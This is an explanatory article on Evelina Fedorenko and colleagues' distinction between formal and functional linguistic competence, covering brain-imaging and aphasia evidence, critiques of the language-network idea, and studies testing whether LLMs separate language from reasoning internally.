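# Evelina Fedorenko on Language Models: Formal and Functional Linguistic Competence

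## What is the difference between formal and functional competence, and what in the brain supports it?

Formal linguistic competence is the ability to get a language's word formation, word meanings, grammar and statistical patterns right. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, knowledge, a grasp of the situation and some understanding of other people. A group of linguists and cognitive scientists has proposed distinguishing the two when judging AI systems that write, because they depend on different areas of the human brain.

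Evelina Fedorenko, a cognitive neuroscientist at MIT, has spent some fifteen years mapping the brain areas that process language. She and five colleagues set out the framework in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, released as a preprint in January 2023 and published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2024. Its lead authors are Kyle Mahowald, a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin, and Anna Ivanova, a cognitive scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The other three are Idan Blank, Nancy Kanwisher and Joshua Tenenbaum.

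Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn from massive amounts of text. An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In pretraining, the network predicts a token from the ones before it, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and uses the error to adjust the network's parameters. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, after pretraining, for a particular task or way of behaving.

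### The two competences

Formal competence includes knowledge of a language's sounds, words and sentences. English speakers can tell that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, though neither is one. They also know how to build new words from parts, which words can fill each slot in a sentence, and how to form sentences. Mahowald and colleagues concentrate on sentences. In standard English, "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" is correct and "The dogs in my bedroom is asleep" is not, because the verb must agree with "dogs" rather than the closer singular noun, "bedroom." Formal competence also includes knowing exceptions to general rules. For example, "a days" is ungrammatical, but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine.

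Making a request, flattering a colleague or working through an argument takes much more than well-formed sentences. Mahowald and colleagues define functional competence as the capacities that real language use requires but that are not specific to language, and they discuss four of them.

Formal reasoning includes logic, mathematics, computational thinking and solving unfamiliar problems. The paper attributes it in people to the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that become active in many hard tasks, including reading computer code. These areas support formal reasoning even when a problem is presented in words. For world knowledge, both factual and commonsense, the paper names no single network and relies on evidence from patients. People with semantic dementia, a degenerative disease, can continue to speak while failing at tasks that require knowledge such as the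 usual color of pumpkins, even when the tasks use pictures instead of words. People with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, often show the opposite pattern.

Situation tracking means keeping track of who and what is where as a story or conversation unfolds. The brain's language areas do not seem to follow structure beyond the clause. The default network, which follows stories with or without words, probably tracks that longer structure. Social reasoning, the fourth domain, helps a listener work out whether "Water!" is a plea from someone dying of thirst or an order to a waiter. The theory of mind network, a group of areas active when a person infers what someone else believes or wants, responds more strongly to jokes, sarcasm and hints than to literal speech.

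Both formal and functional competence involve meaning. Formal competence includes knowing what words mean and how their meanings combine. General conceptual knowledge counts as functional because people can use it without words, for instance to make sense of a picture.

"Competence" also differs here from its older use in linguistics. For Noam Chomsky, it means what a speaker knows of a language, as opposed to performance, which is how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion, including any slips. Mahowald and colleagues set this contrast aside because the two are often hard to separate in both people and models.

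### How the brain evidence works

The case for two competences depends heavily on the language network, a set of connected areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. It responds to speech, writing and signing, and is active in both understanding and producing language. Mahowald and colleagues define formal competence as the set of computations that, in humans, take place within this network. If the network also handled algebra, researchers could still test grammar and algebra separately, but they would have much less reason to treat them as different kinds of ability.

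One way to check is with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Fedorenko's method starts by finding the language areas separately in each person. For a few minutes, the participant reads sentences and strings of pronounceable nonwords, such as "u bizby acworrily mape las pome". The areas that respond more to the sentences count as that person's language network. The same person then does arithmetic, solves logic puzzles, reads computer code or thinks about another person's beliefs, and the researchers measure how strongly those areas respond.

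Locating the language areas in each person separately matters because they lie next to areas with other functions, and their exact position varies from brain to brain. Averaging many brains point by point blurs neighbouring areas together. According to The New York Times (2024), when Fedorenko began this work in 2009, studies had found the same regions active in language and arithmetic. She and others came to attribute this overlap to crude scans and averaging. She had expected some overlap herself. In Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language*, she recalls that she started out thinking language was a core part of high-level thought, and looked for areas that would process hierarchical structure of any kind, whether in sentences, music or mathematics. After scanning about 1,400 people, her group has found no such areas in the language network,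 which she now calls "a glorified parser".

In *The language network as a natural kind*, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) review evidence that language drives these areas at least twice as strongly as any non-linguistic task or input in their comparison, including music, numbers, faces and other people's thoughts. The areas also respond as strongly to a list of unrelated sentences as to a connected passage, which is why situation tracking counts as functional competence.

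A brain scan can show that an area is active during a task, but not that the task requires it. For example, judging the meaning of pictures produces some response in the language areas of healthy adults, yet people with severe aphasia do it without difficulty. Studying people with brain damage is therefore a stronger test. People with global aphasia lose nearly all ability to speak and to understand language, apart from a small set of words. If a kind of thinking depended on words and grammar, they should lose that too. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) collect cases of people with severe language impairments who can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, find their way around and work out what someone else believes.

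Many other patients lose language and reasoning together. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev give those cases less weight because a stroke can damage neighbouring areas that have different functions. Joint losses would therefore be expected whether or not the two abilities depend on the same brain areas. Cases where one ability survives without the other are much stronger evidence that the two are separate.

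### Logic without language

Researchers had tested formal logic this way less than arithmetic or social reasoning, although philosophers have often singled it out as the kind of thought that most needs language. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) used both methods to study it in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*. Hope Kean, who led the study, works in Fedorenko's laboratory, and Fedorenko is the senior author.

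The main task needs no words. A participant sees a list of numbers and the list it turns into (5, 7 becomes 7, 5, 7), guesses the rule, applies it to a new list and learns whether the guess was right. Some rules add 2 to every number, some delete repeats, and some rotate the list. Two men took part, S.A. (aged 78) and G.S. (aged 50), both with extensive damage to the left frontal and temporal lobes. They performed at or near chance on several grammar tests and had marked trouble telling who did what to whom in sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin".

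S.A. worked out 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40. Neither differed significantly from a control group of 40 people of similar age, who each attempted ten rules. On a standard intelligence subtest that involves choosing the missing piece of a pattern of shapes, the two men scored 25 and 26 out of 30, which is 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages. According to *Separating logic and language* (Michalowski, 2026), they could also convey the number rules to the experimenters by gesture or sketch. Comparing one patient with a control group can miss a mild deficit, so the men's reasoning may have been slightly impaired, but these results rule out a loss nearly as large as their loss of language.

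For the scans, 29 healthy adults did different subsets of three tasks. Seventeen did the number rules and the patterns, and 23 did a set of syllogisms. Each task had a harder and an easier version that looked much alike. In the number task, participants either discovered a rule or applied one they already knew. In the pattern task, they found the odd one out among either difficult patterns or obvious ones. The syllogisms contrasted two forms of inference, both starting from a rule such as "if the block is large, then it is not yellow." In the easier form, *modus ponens*, the block is large, so it is not yellow. In the harder form, *modus tollens*, the block is yellow, so it is not large.

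Reading sentences instead of nonwords raised the signal in the language areas by an estimated 1.55 percent. Syllogisms activated these areas too, since participants had to read them, but harder syllogisms produced no detectable increase over easier ones (−0.04). Neither did harder patterns (0.15). Rule discovery produced a small, statistically reliable increase of 0.26. Kean and colleagues' phrase "not engaged" is therefore slightly too strong for this task, although the response was still no higher than the response to reading nonwords.

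The study also complicates the account of which brain systems support functional competence. Discovering rules and solving patterns strongly engaged the multiple demand network, as Mahowald and colleagues would have predicted, but syllogisms instead activated a different group of frontal and parietal areas. "Formal reasoning" therefore probably depends on at least two brain systems.

The evidence that deduction survives aphasia is limited. The patients could not attempt the syllogisms, which are verbal, so the evidence comes from the pattern test, which mixes deduction with rule-guessing. Two patients is also a very small sample. Kean and colleagues reply that such profound language loss is rare and that someone with milder aphasia might be reasoning with what remained of the language network.

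### Disputes over the evidence

Several neuroscientists doubt that the brain contains a language network of the kind Fedorenko describes. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, call the method circular because researchers define the network by its response to language and then test the same regions for selectivity to language. They add that averaging activity over large areas hides variation within them, and that reading isolated sentences in a scanner is very little like ordinary conversation. They also ask whether the network would still understand text if it were cut out of the brain and kept alive in a vat.

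Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev published a reply, and their original review had already addressed the charge of circularity. They use one part of the data to find the language areas and another to measure the response. They can also find the same network without a language task, by identifying areas whose activity rises and falls together. The charge also seems weak because choosing areas that prefer sentences to nonwords does not guarantee that they will stay quiet during arithmetic. The point about averaging is harder to dismiss, because small groups of cells with other functions could go unnoticed inside a large region. As for the vat, a network that only parses probably would not understand much on its own.

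Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, call the idea of a single, unified language network "a misconception". They point to language problems after strokes in the thalamus and to contributions from the cerebellum, and they argue that comparing sentences with nonwords is a poor way to find areas that process word meaning. The disagreement is partly about definitions. When someone says "It is cold in here" to mean that the window should be shut, Forkel and Hagoort assign the inference to the theory of mind network, as Mahowald and colleagues do. But they count it as part of commanding a language, while Mahowald and colleagues count it as functional competence. On anatomy, Fedorenko's group has since moved somewhat closer to its critics' view. MIT's *The brain's language network is more extensive than previously thought* reports that scans of more than 700 people revealed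 17 additional regions that appear to play a role in language, some of them in the cerebellum and hippocampus. Together they fill about 5 percent of the brain. The distinction between formal and functional competence requires a specialised language network, and a scattered network can still be specialised.

Murphy and Woolnough (2024), in *The language network is topographically diverse and driven by rapid syntactic inferences*, object to an "overreliance on fMRI-based language-selectivity criteria" and to a "monolithic" picture of the network. Blood flow changes over seconds and grammatical processing takes fractions of a second, so fMRI could miss brief events. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev answered this letter too, and Kean and colleagues concede that reasoning might recruit language for moments too short for fMRI to catch, which recordings from inside the skull could reveal. The aphasia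 results limit how much such moments could matter, since the patients reasoned well with most of their language network destroyed.

Other critics accept much of the anatomy but dispute how much follows from it. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson argue that language is not only separate from thought but also serves communication. They say languages show signs of efficient transmission, and The New York Times gives two examples: frequent words tend to be short, and a study of 37 languages found that grammar keeps related words close together. Chomsky has long held the opposite view, citing the ambiguity of words as a sign that language is poorly designed for communication. Jeffrey Watumull, in a rejoinder titled *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, maintains that language creates thoughts and serves primarily for communicating with oneself. The framework for judging LLMs requires language and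 reasoning to be separable in adults, whatever purpose language serves or first evolved to serve.

Guy Dove, a philosopher at the University of Louisville, told The New York Times that Fedorenko and her colleagues go too far in excluding language from complex thought. He argues that thought does not need language but that language can enhance it, as when a person thinking about democracy rehearses conversations about it. Nearly all of the patient evidence is compatible with this view, because it bears much more on whether people can think without language than on whether they think better with it. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson call the evidence on such benefits complex and controversial. They suggest that the benefit may come from symbols in general. The word "nine" compresses an array of nine objects, but so does the numeral "9", which does not require the language network.

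Fedorenko and her co-authors on the Kean study argue that talking to oneself is useful because words let a person record partial results, as digits or a Venn diagram do, while the reasoning itself happens in some other format. Experiments that occupy the inner voice, for instance by having people repeat syllables while they solve a problem, sometimes do impair performance. Kean and colleagues respond that repeating syllables mostly occupies areas that plan and perceive speech sounds, and that many of these experiments lack an equally difficult non-verbal distraction for comparison. These points make the effects of inner speech weak evidence that people think in words and grammar, but they don't show that inner speech is useless.

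Some theories hold that language helps build the capacity for certain kinds of thought during childhood, after which the mature brain can manage without it. Evidence from adults with aphasia cannot refute these theories, because the patients had language while they were growing up. S.A. was 45 when his brain was damaged, and G.S. was 48. Studies of young children conflict. Some report that infants reason by elimination before they can speak, while others find that children still fail simple versions of the task at two and a half. Kean and colleagues leave open whether a person needs exposure to language to learn to reason logically.

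Mahowald and colleagues concede that language is tied to other kinds of thinking. Babies learn new categories more easily when they hear a label for them, children who gain access to language late also develop social reasoning late, and even among adults, knowing particular number words predicts the ability to represent exact numbers. They extend this reasoning to machines, writing that because language carries so much information about the world, a model that learns from text alone could in principle acquire much of functional competence.

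## Does fluent text show that a model thinks, and how should thinking be tested?

Until recently, anyone who exchanged messages with a fluent stranger could assume that the stranger knew things, wanted things and could reason. LLMs made that assumption unsafe. Mahowald and colleagues use the evidence from the human brain to explain why, and their argument has five steps:

1. People treat speech as a window onto a mind, because until now every fluent speaker they met was a person.
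2. In people, forming sentences and thinking rely on different brain areas, and either ability can survive damage to the other.
3. Fluency and thought usually appear together because most people have both, so the pairing may not hold for a machine.
4. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text. This teaches it the patterns of a language, but may or may not teach it to reason.
5. Fluent text alone is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons or understands.

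The second step is weaker than it looks, because people with global aphasia can think without language, whereas the worry about LLMs is language without thought. The nearest human case is semantic dementia, which erodes everyday knowledge but spares speech. Eliza, a chatbot from the 1960s, is a clearer example. It mostly rephrased what users typed according to simple rules, yet people credited it with intelligence and intentions.

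### Two fallacies from one assumption

Mahowald and colleagues call the first mistake the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy. They link its appeal to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test a machine by whether a questioner can tell it from a person in conversation. In a popular article that MIT News summarised, Fedorenko and four of her five co-authors warned that it is "all too easy to mistake fluent speech for fluent thought".

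The second mistake is the "bad at thought -> bad at language" fallacy, in which a critic concludes that an LLM is a poor model of human language because it fails at arithmetic or common sense. This is logically equivalent to the first fallacy, because if good language guaranteed good thought, poor thought would guarantee poor language. Such critics therefore share an assumption with enthusiasts who think an LLM is intelligent because it writes well.

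Rejecting the second fallacy amounts to a defence of LLMs. The brain's language areas cannot multiply or follow a story from one paragraph to the next either, so an LLM that fails at these tasks could still be a good model of what those areas do. Chomsky said in 2019 that deep learning was useful in the way a bulldozer is, but that it revealed nothing about human language. Mahowald and colleagues disagree, because LLMs have learned grammatical structure that some theorists thought no system could learn from the statistics of text alone.

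### What models had learned by 2024

Much of the evidence for formal competence comes from minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. For example, "The truck has clearly tipped over" is grammatical, but "The truck has ever tipped over" is not. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. On BLiMP, a benchmark made of such pairs, one model cited by Mahowald and colleagues scored 86 percent, compared with 89 percent for people. The model came from BabyLM, a competition that limits training text to 10 million or 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear. The leading LLMs learn from far more language than any child encounters, so their success could not show that a child's amount is enough to learn grammar.

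A model could also score well by remembering which words tend to occur together. To rule this out, researchers use sentences in which nearby words mislead, such as "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", or sentences that make no sense, such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep". Models usually choose the right verb in both. They are also somewhat sensitive to a variant of "Surprising though it may be" with another clause inserted, as in "Surprising though I know it may be", even though a search of 7 billion sentences found only 58 examples. Since models do not accept every equally rare string, they must have generalised from more common sentences. But BERT, an early model, could treat an invented word as a noun or a verb only after seeing it several times.

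Mahowald and colleagues use the sentence "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" to show how a model might recognize correct form without understanding meaning. Models can tell whether a sentence of this type is well formed. A person who reads the sentence and then learns that the syntax has improved will conclude that the semantics has improved too, but models had trouble with such inferences in the studies that Mahowald and colleagues cite.

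They present this as formal competence without functional competence, which is debatable because their own definition counts how word meanings combine as part of formal competence. Someone who does not realise that the construction links two quantities has arguably not learned what it means, which would be a formal failure.

The functional failures in the 2024 paper are easier to classify, but they are failures of older models. GPT-3, from 2020, could add two-digit numbers but could not reliably add three-digit ones, and GPT-4, from 2023, did well with small numbers and badly with large ones. Models of that period also stated falsehoods, gave different answers when a question was reworded, and lost track of which things existed, as in "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Later models, trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, are much better at arithmetic.

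False-belief tests caused the most controversy. In a typical story, one character moves an object while another is away, and the model must identify where the absent character thinks the object is. One researcher announced that LLMs had mastered these tests. Another soon added simple controls, such as having someone tell the absent character about the move, and accuracy fell below chance. A model that had merely learned how such stories usually end would fail in this way because it would still give the old location.

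### Benjamin Riley's essay

Fluent writing is poor evidence that a model can think, but other evidence in a text can be good. A correct solution to an unfamiliar mathematical problem is good evidence of mathematical ability even if it is clumsily worded, while elegant prose about mathematics is poor evidence of it. The weakness of fluency as evidence also does not show that LLMs cannot think. Mahowald and colleagues state that they do not consider functional competence "out of reach for language-based models".

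Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, drew a much stronger conclusion in a November 2025 essay for The Verge, which cited the paper by Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson on language as a tool for communication. Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'* quotes his central claim that, because human thinking is largely independent of language, there is "little reason to believe ever more sophisticated modeling of language" will produce intelligence equal to ours. Futurism's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent* presented this as an expert's case that LLMs are "fundamentally incapable of being intelligent". Riley reported that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the psychologist Alison Gopnik praised the essay, and that a US federal court decision cited it within days.

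*The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply on Substack, argues that Riley misread Fedorenko. She and her co-authors wrote that language "reflects" the sophistication of human thought, and a reflection must share some structure with what it reflects. Even if two systems are separate in the brain, the output of one can carry a great deal of information about the other. For instance, a reader can infer much of what riding a bicycle involves from a detailed description of it.

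The reply is right on its main point, that studies of what people can do after losing language do not show what a neural network can learn from an enormous body of text written by thinking people. But it goes too far in concluding that a system able to process language can make inferences from the structure of thought within it. A model may fail to extract information that is in the text, as the false-belief results showed for the models of 2023.

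Text also leaves out some of the information. Riley points to tacit knowledge, the things people can do but cannot easily explain. Mahowald and colleagues make the related point that people seldom write down what everyone already knows, so common sense is underrepresented in text. They also doubted that predicting words would be enough by itself. Riley's narrower claim, that more text alone will not produce superhuman machines, is therefore fairly close to their view. They do not make his broader claim about what LLMs can ever be, and the brain evidence does not support it.

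### Have models really mastered form?

Other critics think the 2024 paper gives LLMs too much credit. Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, argue that people who know a grammatical rule reliably notice when a sentence breaks it, whereas ChatGPT caught some agreement errors and missed others. It once defended a faulty sentence by claiming that "was" agreed with the plural "sounds". It also rejected a sentence about a child eating breakfast with dirty socks, apparently because it treated the socks as part of the meal. Leivada and colleagues consider these errors different in kind from human lapses.

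Their examples are a few exchanges with a chatbot from early 2023, so they are weak evidence about LLMs in general. Asking a model to judge and explain a sentence also tests whether it can talk about grammar, which many competent speakers do badly. Their more lasting objection is that the line between formal and functional competence blurs when meaning is involved, as in "the better the syntax".

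Working out who did what to whom in a sentence falls fairly clearly on the formal side. It engages the language network, and it is hard to claim that a system understands a language without it. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025), Denning, Guo and colleagues, including Idan Blank, an author of the 2024 paper, tested whether word prediction alone teaches this ability. They compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with two others. One had the same meaning in a different form ("The author was saved by the lawyer"), and the other had the same form with the roles reversed ("The author saved the lawyer").

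They ran the sentences through four models that had received only pretraining, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and measured how similar the resulting patterns of internal activity were. In all four, the original was closer to the sentence with reversed roles than to the one with the same meaning. When 117 people rated the similarity of such pairs, they judged the original closer to the sentence with the same meaning.

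Denning and colleagues then looked elsewhere in the models for information about who did what to whom. A program trained to detect matching roles found little in the models' hidden units, which carry each layer's representation of the text, but did much better with some of BERT's attention heads, which determine how much each word draws on the others. So at least one model had extracted this information, but it influenced the model's overall representation of a sentence much less than it influences human judgments.

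In *When word order matters* (2025, revised May 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki made a similar comparison with the brain itself. They scanned 30 people reading 108 sentences, many of which used nearly the same words in different roles. For each pair of sentences, they calculated how similar the two brain responses were and how similar a model's two representations were. They then checked whether these similarities were correlated across pairs.

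For sentence pairs that shared most of their words, a baseline that ignored word order had a correlation of −0.204 with the language network. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most LLMs, averaged −0.045. A hybrid model that explicitly labels each word's role did best, at 0.070. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers do not combine words and structure the way the brain does.

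These results are less damaging to the claim of formal mastery than they first appear. Even the best correlation was tiny. People's similarity ratings for the sentences barely correlated with the brain data, so the scans are an uncertain measure of what readers understood. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the same pairs, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any other method they tried. The hybrid model also uses GPT-4 to identify the roles. Fodor and colleagues say explicitly that their results do not show that transformers fail to represent who did what to whom.

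The study by Fodor and Wehbe (2026) weakens a supporting argument in the 2024 paper. Mahowald and colleagues note that researchers can predict activity in the language network from the internal states of LLMs, and they take this as a sign that the two perform similar computations. Fodor and Wehbe examined what such predictions depend on, using scans of three people who each listened to 80 autobiographical stories. About 60 percent of the explained variation came from words and their senses, and 30 percent from grammar and roles. Much of the match could therefore exist even if LLMs and the language network handle grammar quite differently.

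Mahowald and colleagues limited their claim of mastery to English and warned against extending it to languages with little digital text. More recent evidence from Kiswahili is encouraging. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tested 121 models on 135 questions, and the two best, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.7 Flash, each answered 97.78 percent correctly. But the questions cover the foundations of early literacy, which are only part of formal competence, and Kiswahili has many more speakers than most languages.

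### Testing the two competences separately

If fluency proves little about thinking, a model shouldn't be able to pass a test of thinking through fluency alone. Such tests are hard to design because one task can require several abilities. To answer a question about a false-belief story, for example, a model must parse the sentences, keep track of where an object is and infer what a character believes, so a wrong answer could come from a failure at any of the three. Mahowald and colleagues recommend benchmarks that separate formal from functional competence and the functional abilities from one another. A tester could first check that the model can answer questions about the story that don't require inferring beliefs, and then ask one that does.

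A model can also answer correctly without having the ability being tested. In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, some models learned to answer yes whenever the two shared many words, and their accuracy could drop to chance when testers removed that clue. Mahowald and colleagues therefore advise varying the task, the wording and the scenario. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Humans and in Machines*, Ivanova (2025) proposes borrowing methods from the study of human intelligence, where researchers have long had to work out which ability a task measures.

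They also warn against relying on single examples, which people on both sides of the debate do. Leivada and colleagues used individual ChatGPT errors to argue that LLMs lack grammar. *The Larger Language Mistake* ends with a single success, in which Claude Opus 4.5 was given a parody of a scientific paper with every content word replaced by "chicken" and inferred from the layout and numbers that the original was probably about image or video compression. The inference is impressive if the model made it from scratch, but the parody is famous, and the training data may have included it or discussions of it.

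Testers should ask whether the test materials, or similar ones, were in the training data, and whether developers fine-tuned the model for the task. Grammatical ability appears in many models after pretraining alone, while success at functional tasks has often depended on further training. A high score after such training still reflects a real ability, but it is not evidence that the model gained that ability by predicting text. Companies often keep their training data secret, which makes both questions hard to answer, so Mahowald and colleagues expect useful science to come increasingly from open models. However, results from open models may not hold for the most capable closed ones.

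World knowledge is an especially awkward case. Arithmetic is plainly different from grammar, but knowing what "help" means is hard to separate from knowing what helping involves. In the abstract of a 2023 workshop talk with the same title as the 2024 paper, the speaker calls the distinction "much less clear-cut" here. Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK), a benchmark that Fedorenko and Ivanova helped to create, is an attempt to test such knowledge while controlling for wording. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences, and within each pair the wording differs only slightly. An item on left and right might look like this:

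| Context | Fitting target |
|---|---|
| The piano is in front of Maya. Maya turns left. | The piano is to Maya's right. |
| The piano is in front of Maya. Maya turns right. | The piano is to Maya's left. |

Every sentence in the table is grammatical, and neither target is more plausible on its own, so the model has to match each target to its context. A model that simply prefers words repeated from the context would choose the wrong answer, since the fitting target contains "right" when Maya turns left. Testers can also swap in new people, objects and places, which makes memorised answers less useful.

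The first EWoK dataset has 4,374 items in 11 domains, from spatial relations to social interactions such as helping and deceiving. Its creators compared 20 open-weight models, with 1.3 billion to 70 billion parameters, against 12,480 human responses, and every model did worse than people. Scores also varied drastically between domains, which a single overall score for "understanding" would have hidden. These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how current systems perform.

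## Would separate parts for language and reasoning make models better?

Mahowald and colleagues proposed a way to build models as well as a way to test them. They suggested that a model that uses language as people do would probably need modularity, a division into parts that do different jobs, because next-token prediction alone seemed insufficient for functional competence and because the brain separates formal and functional competence. This was speculation at the time, and researchers have since tested some of it by looking inside models.

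### Designed and spontaneous modules

In architectural modularity, developers design the separate parts. The simplest case is an LLM with a calculator. The LLM writes out a sum, a conventional program computes it, and the LLM puts the result into its answer. Other systems attach a memory or a planner.

A more ambitious version uses the LLM to translate a question into code for a separate reasoning program. For a question about a family tree, an LLM fine-tuned on computer code can write a short program that states who is whose parent, and a symbolic reasoner then works out the answer. According to Mahowald and colleagues, modular systems perform well, can learn from smaller datasets and handle unfamiliar kinds of data better.

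Such tools take over only some of the LLM's reasoning. A calculator does long multiplication reliably, but the LLM must still identify that a problem calls for multiplication and pass on the right numbers. If it passes on the wrong ones, the answer to the problem will be wrong even though the calculator's arithmetic is correct.

In emergent modularity, parts of a model specialise during training without anyone assigning them functions. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, give the example of vision networks that learned to recognise both faces and objects and split into two subnetworks, one for each. Developers can also encourage specialisation, for instance by using a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts.

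Mahowald and colleagues concede that a system without separate parts could in principle behave the same way as one with them, but they argue that building in the separation is "perhaps the most fail-safe path" to humanlike language use. A more humanlike model is not necessarily a better one, because a brain-like internal organisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good reasoning.

### Looking for a language network in an LLM

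AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the method that Fedorenko uses on brains to LLMs. They gave the models 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonwords, and selected as "language units" the 1 percent of units whose activity was most clearly higher for the sentences. They then set the activity of these units to zero. Normally, the models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and most still did when an equal number of random units were set to zero instead. Without its language units, Mistral-7B continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Removing the language units also lowered scores on grammar tests much more than removing random units did.

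The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. They found signs of specialisation in only three of ten models, and a similar search for social reasoning found them in four. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, so larger ones might be more specialised.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, argue that even the language result is unreliable. Units are seldom at zero normally, so setting them to zero can damage a model whatever they normally do. Some units are also up to 20 times more active than others in the same layer, and a search for large differences in activity tends to select them. Even rounding the values of these highly active units can ruin a model's performance.

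Ablating random units does not rule this explanation out, because a random sample would contain few of these outliers. It would be better to compare the results with those from ablating units that are equally active but not selective for sentences. The objection is weaker against another finding by AlKhamissi and colleagues, that the selected units respond more to sentences than to equations or computer code.

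### Tracing a task through a model

Hanna and colleagues look for circuits instead. A circuit is the smallest part of a model that can do a task about as well as the whole model can. To find one, researchers need to know which components matter for the task, and they use minimal pairs to find out. In this work, a minimal pair is two nearly identical inputs with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". A method called attribution patching then estimates how much each neuron contributes to the answer:

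1. Run the model on "86 + 15 =" and record the activity of every neuron.
2. Run it on "86 + 16 =" and record the activity again.
3. Subtract each neuron's second value from its first. A neuron that only registers that the problem is an addition will show little difference.
4. Calculate how much a small change in each neuron's activity would shift the model's preference for 101 over 102. This quantity is the gradient.
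5. Multiply the difference by the gradient to get the neuron's score.

Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.9 on the first problem and 0.4 on the second, and its gradient is 2. Its score is 0.5 × 2, or 1. A neuron that reacts strongly to the changed number but doesn't affect the answer scores zero, as does one that affects the answer but has the same activity on both problems. Researchers add up each neuron's scores over hundreds of pairs of problems and keep the neurons with the highest totals.

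They could instead swap the activity of one neuron at a time and rerun the model, but a large LLM has more than a million neurons. Attribution patching needs only the two runs and one backward calculation for the gradients. The result is approximate because the method assumes that a neuron's effect grows in proportion to the change in its activity. They can then use ablation to check whether the high-scoring neurons matter.

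Researchers measure the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of important neurons the tasks share by the number that are important to at least one of them. If two tasks each have 1,000 important neurons and share 229, there are 1,771 different neurons in total, and the overlap is 229/1,771, or 12.9 percent.

### How separate are the parts?

Hanna and colleagues studied five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on five formal and five functional tasks. One formal task was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. One functional task was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a number above 42. They compared connections rather than neurons. For each task, they found the smallest circuit, or set of connections, that kept at least 85 percent of the model's performance. On average, no task needed more than 5 percent of a model's connections.

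The median overlap was 0.15 between the circuits for two formal tasks and 0.11 between those for a formal and a functional task. If these models had a counterpart to the brain's language network, the first figure should be high and the second close to zero. The wording of the functional tasks does not seem to explain their overlap with the formal ones. An earlier version of the paper, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), included symbolic arithmetic and a task of repeating the last of four random tokens, and the circuits for these two tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal circuits.

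The division was clearer when Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks. They scored a circuit 1 if it did a task as well as the full model, and 0 if it did no better than the full model given the other input of the minimal pair. The median was 0.11 for formal circuits on other formal tasks and 0.14 for functional circuits on other functional tasks. When circuits were run on tasks of the other kind, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. Circuits worked better on tasks of their own kind, but even then they usually recovered little of the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues suggest that grammar tasks use different combinations of components from a common pool. A single language module would instead be necessary for all of them.

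Han and colleagues, who include Fedorenko, found much sharper divisions. They studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning (such as whether an object will float) and social reasoning (such as how someone will feel after losing a competition). For each task, they took the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest scores. The average overlap between two tasks' sets, measured as the percentage of all neurons in either set that were in both, was 12.9 percent within a domain and 3.0 percent across domains. If each set had 1,000 neurons, two tasks would share 229 within a domain and 58 across domains. Two random sets of that size would share about one, so the domains are far from completely separate.

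They then tested the neurons by ablation. While the model did one task, they replaced the activity of the neurons important for a different task with the values it would have had on the other half of the minimal pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they were not.

| Domain of the neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
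|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

For social reasoning, the difference between the two ablation figures was not statistically significant. The size of the losses also depends on the method, because the substituted activity pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one model, substituting activity lowered performance within formal reasoning by 32.9 points, whereas setting the same neurons to their average activity lowered it by only 8.0. The losses were still larger within the domain than outside it.

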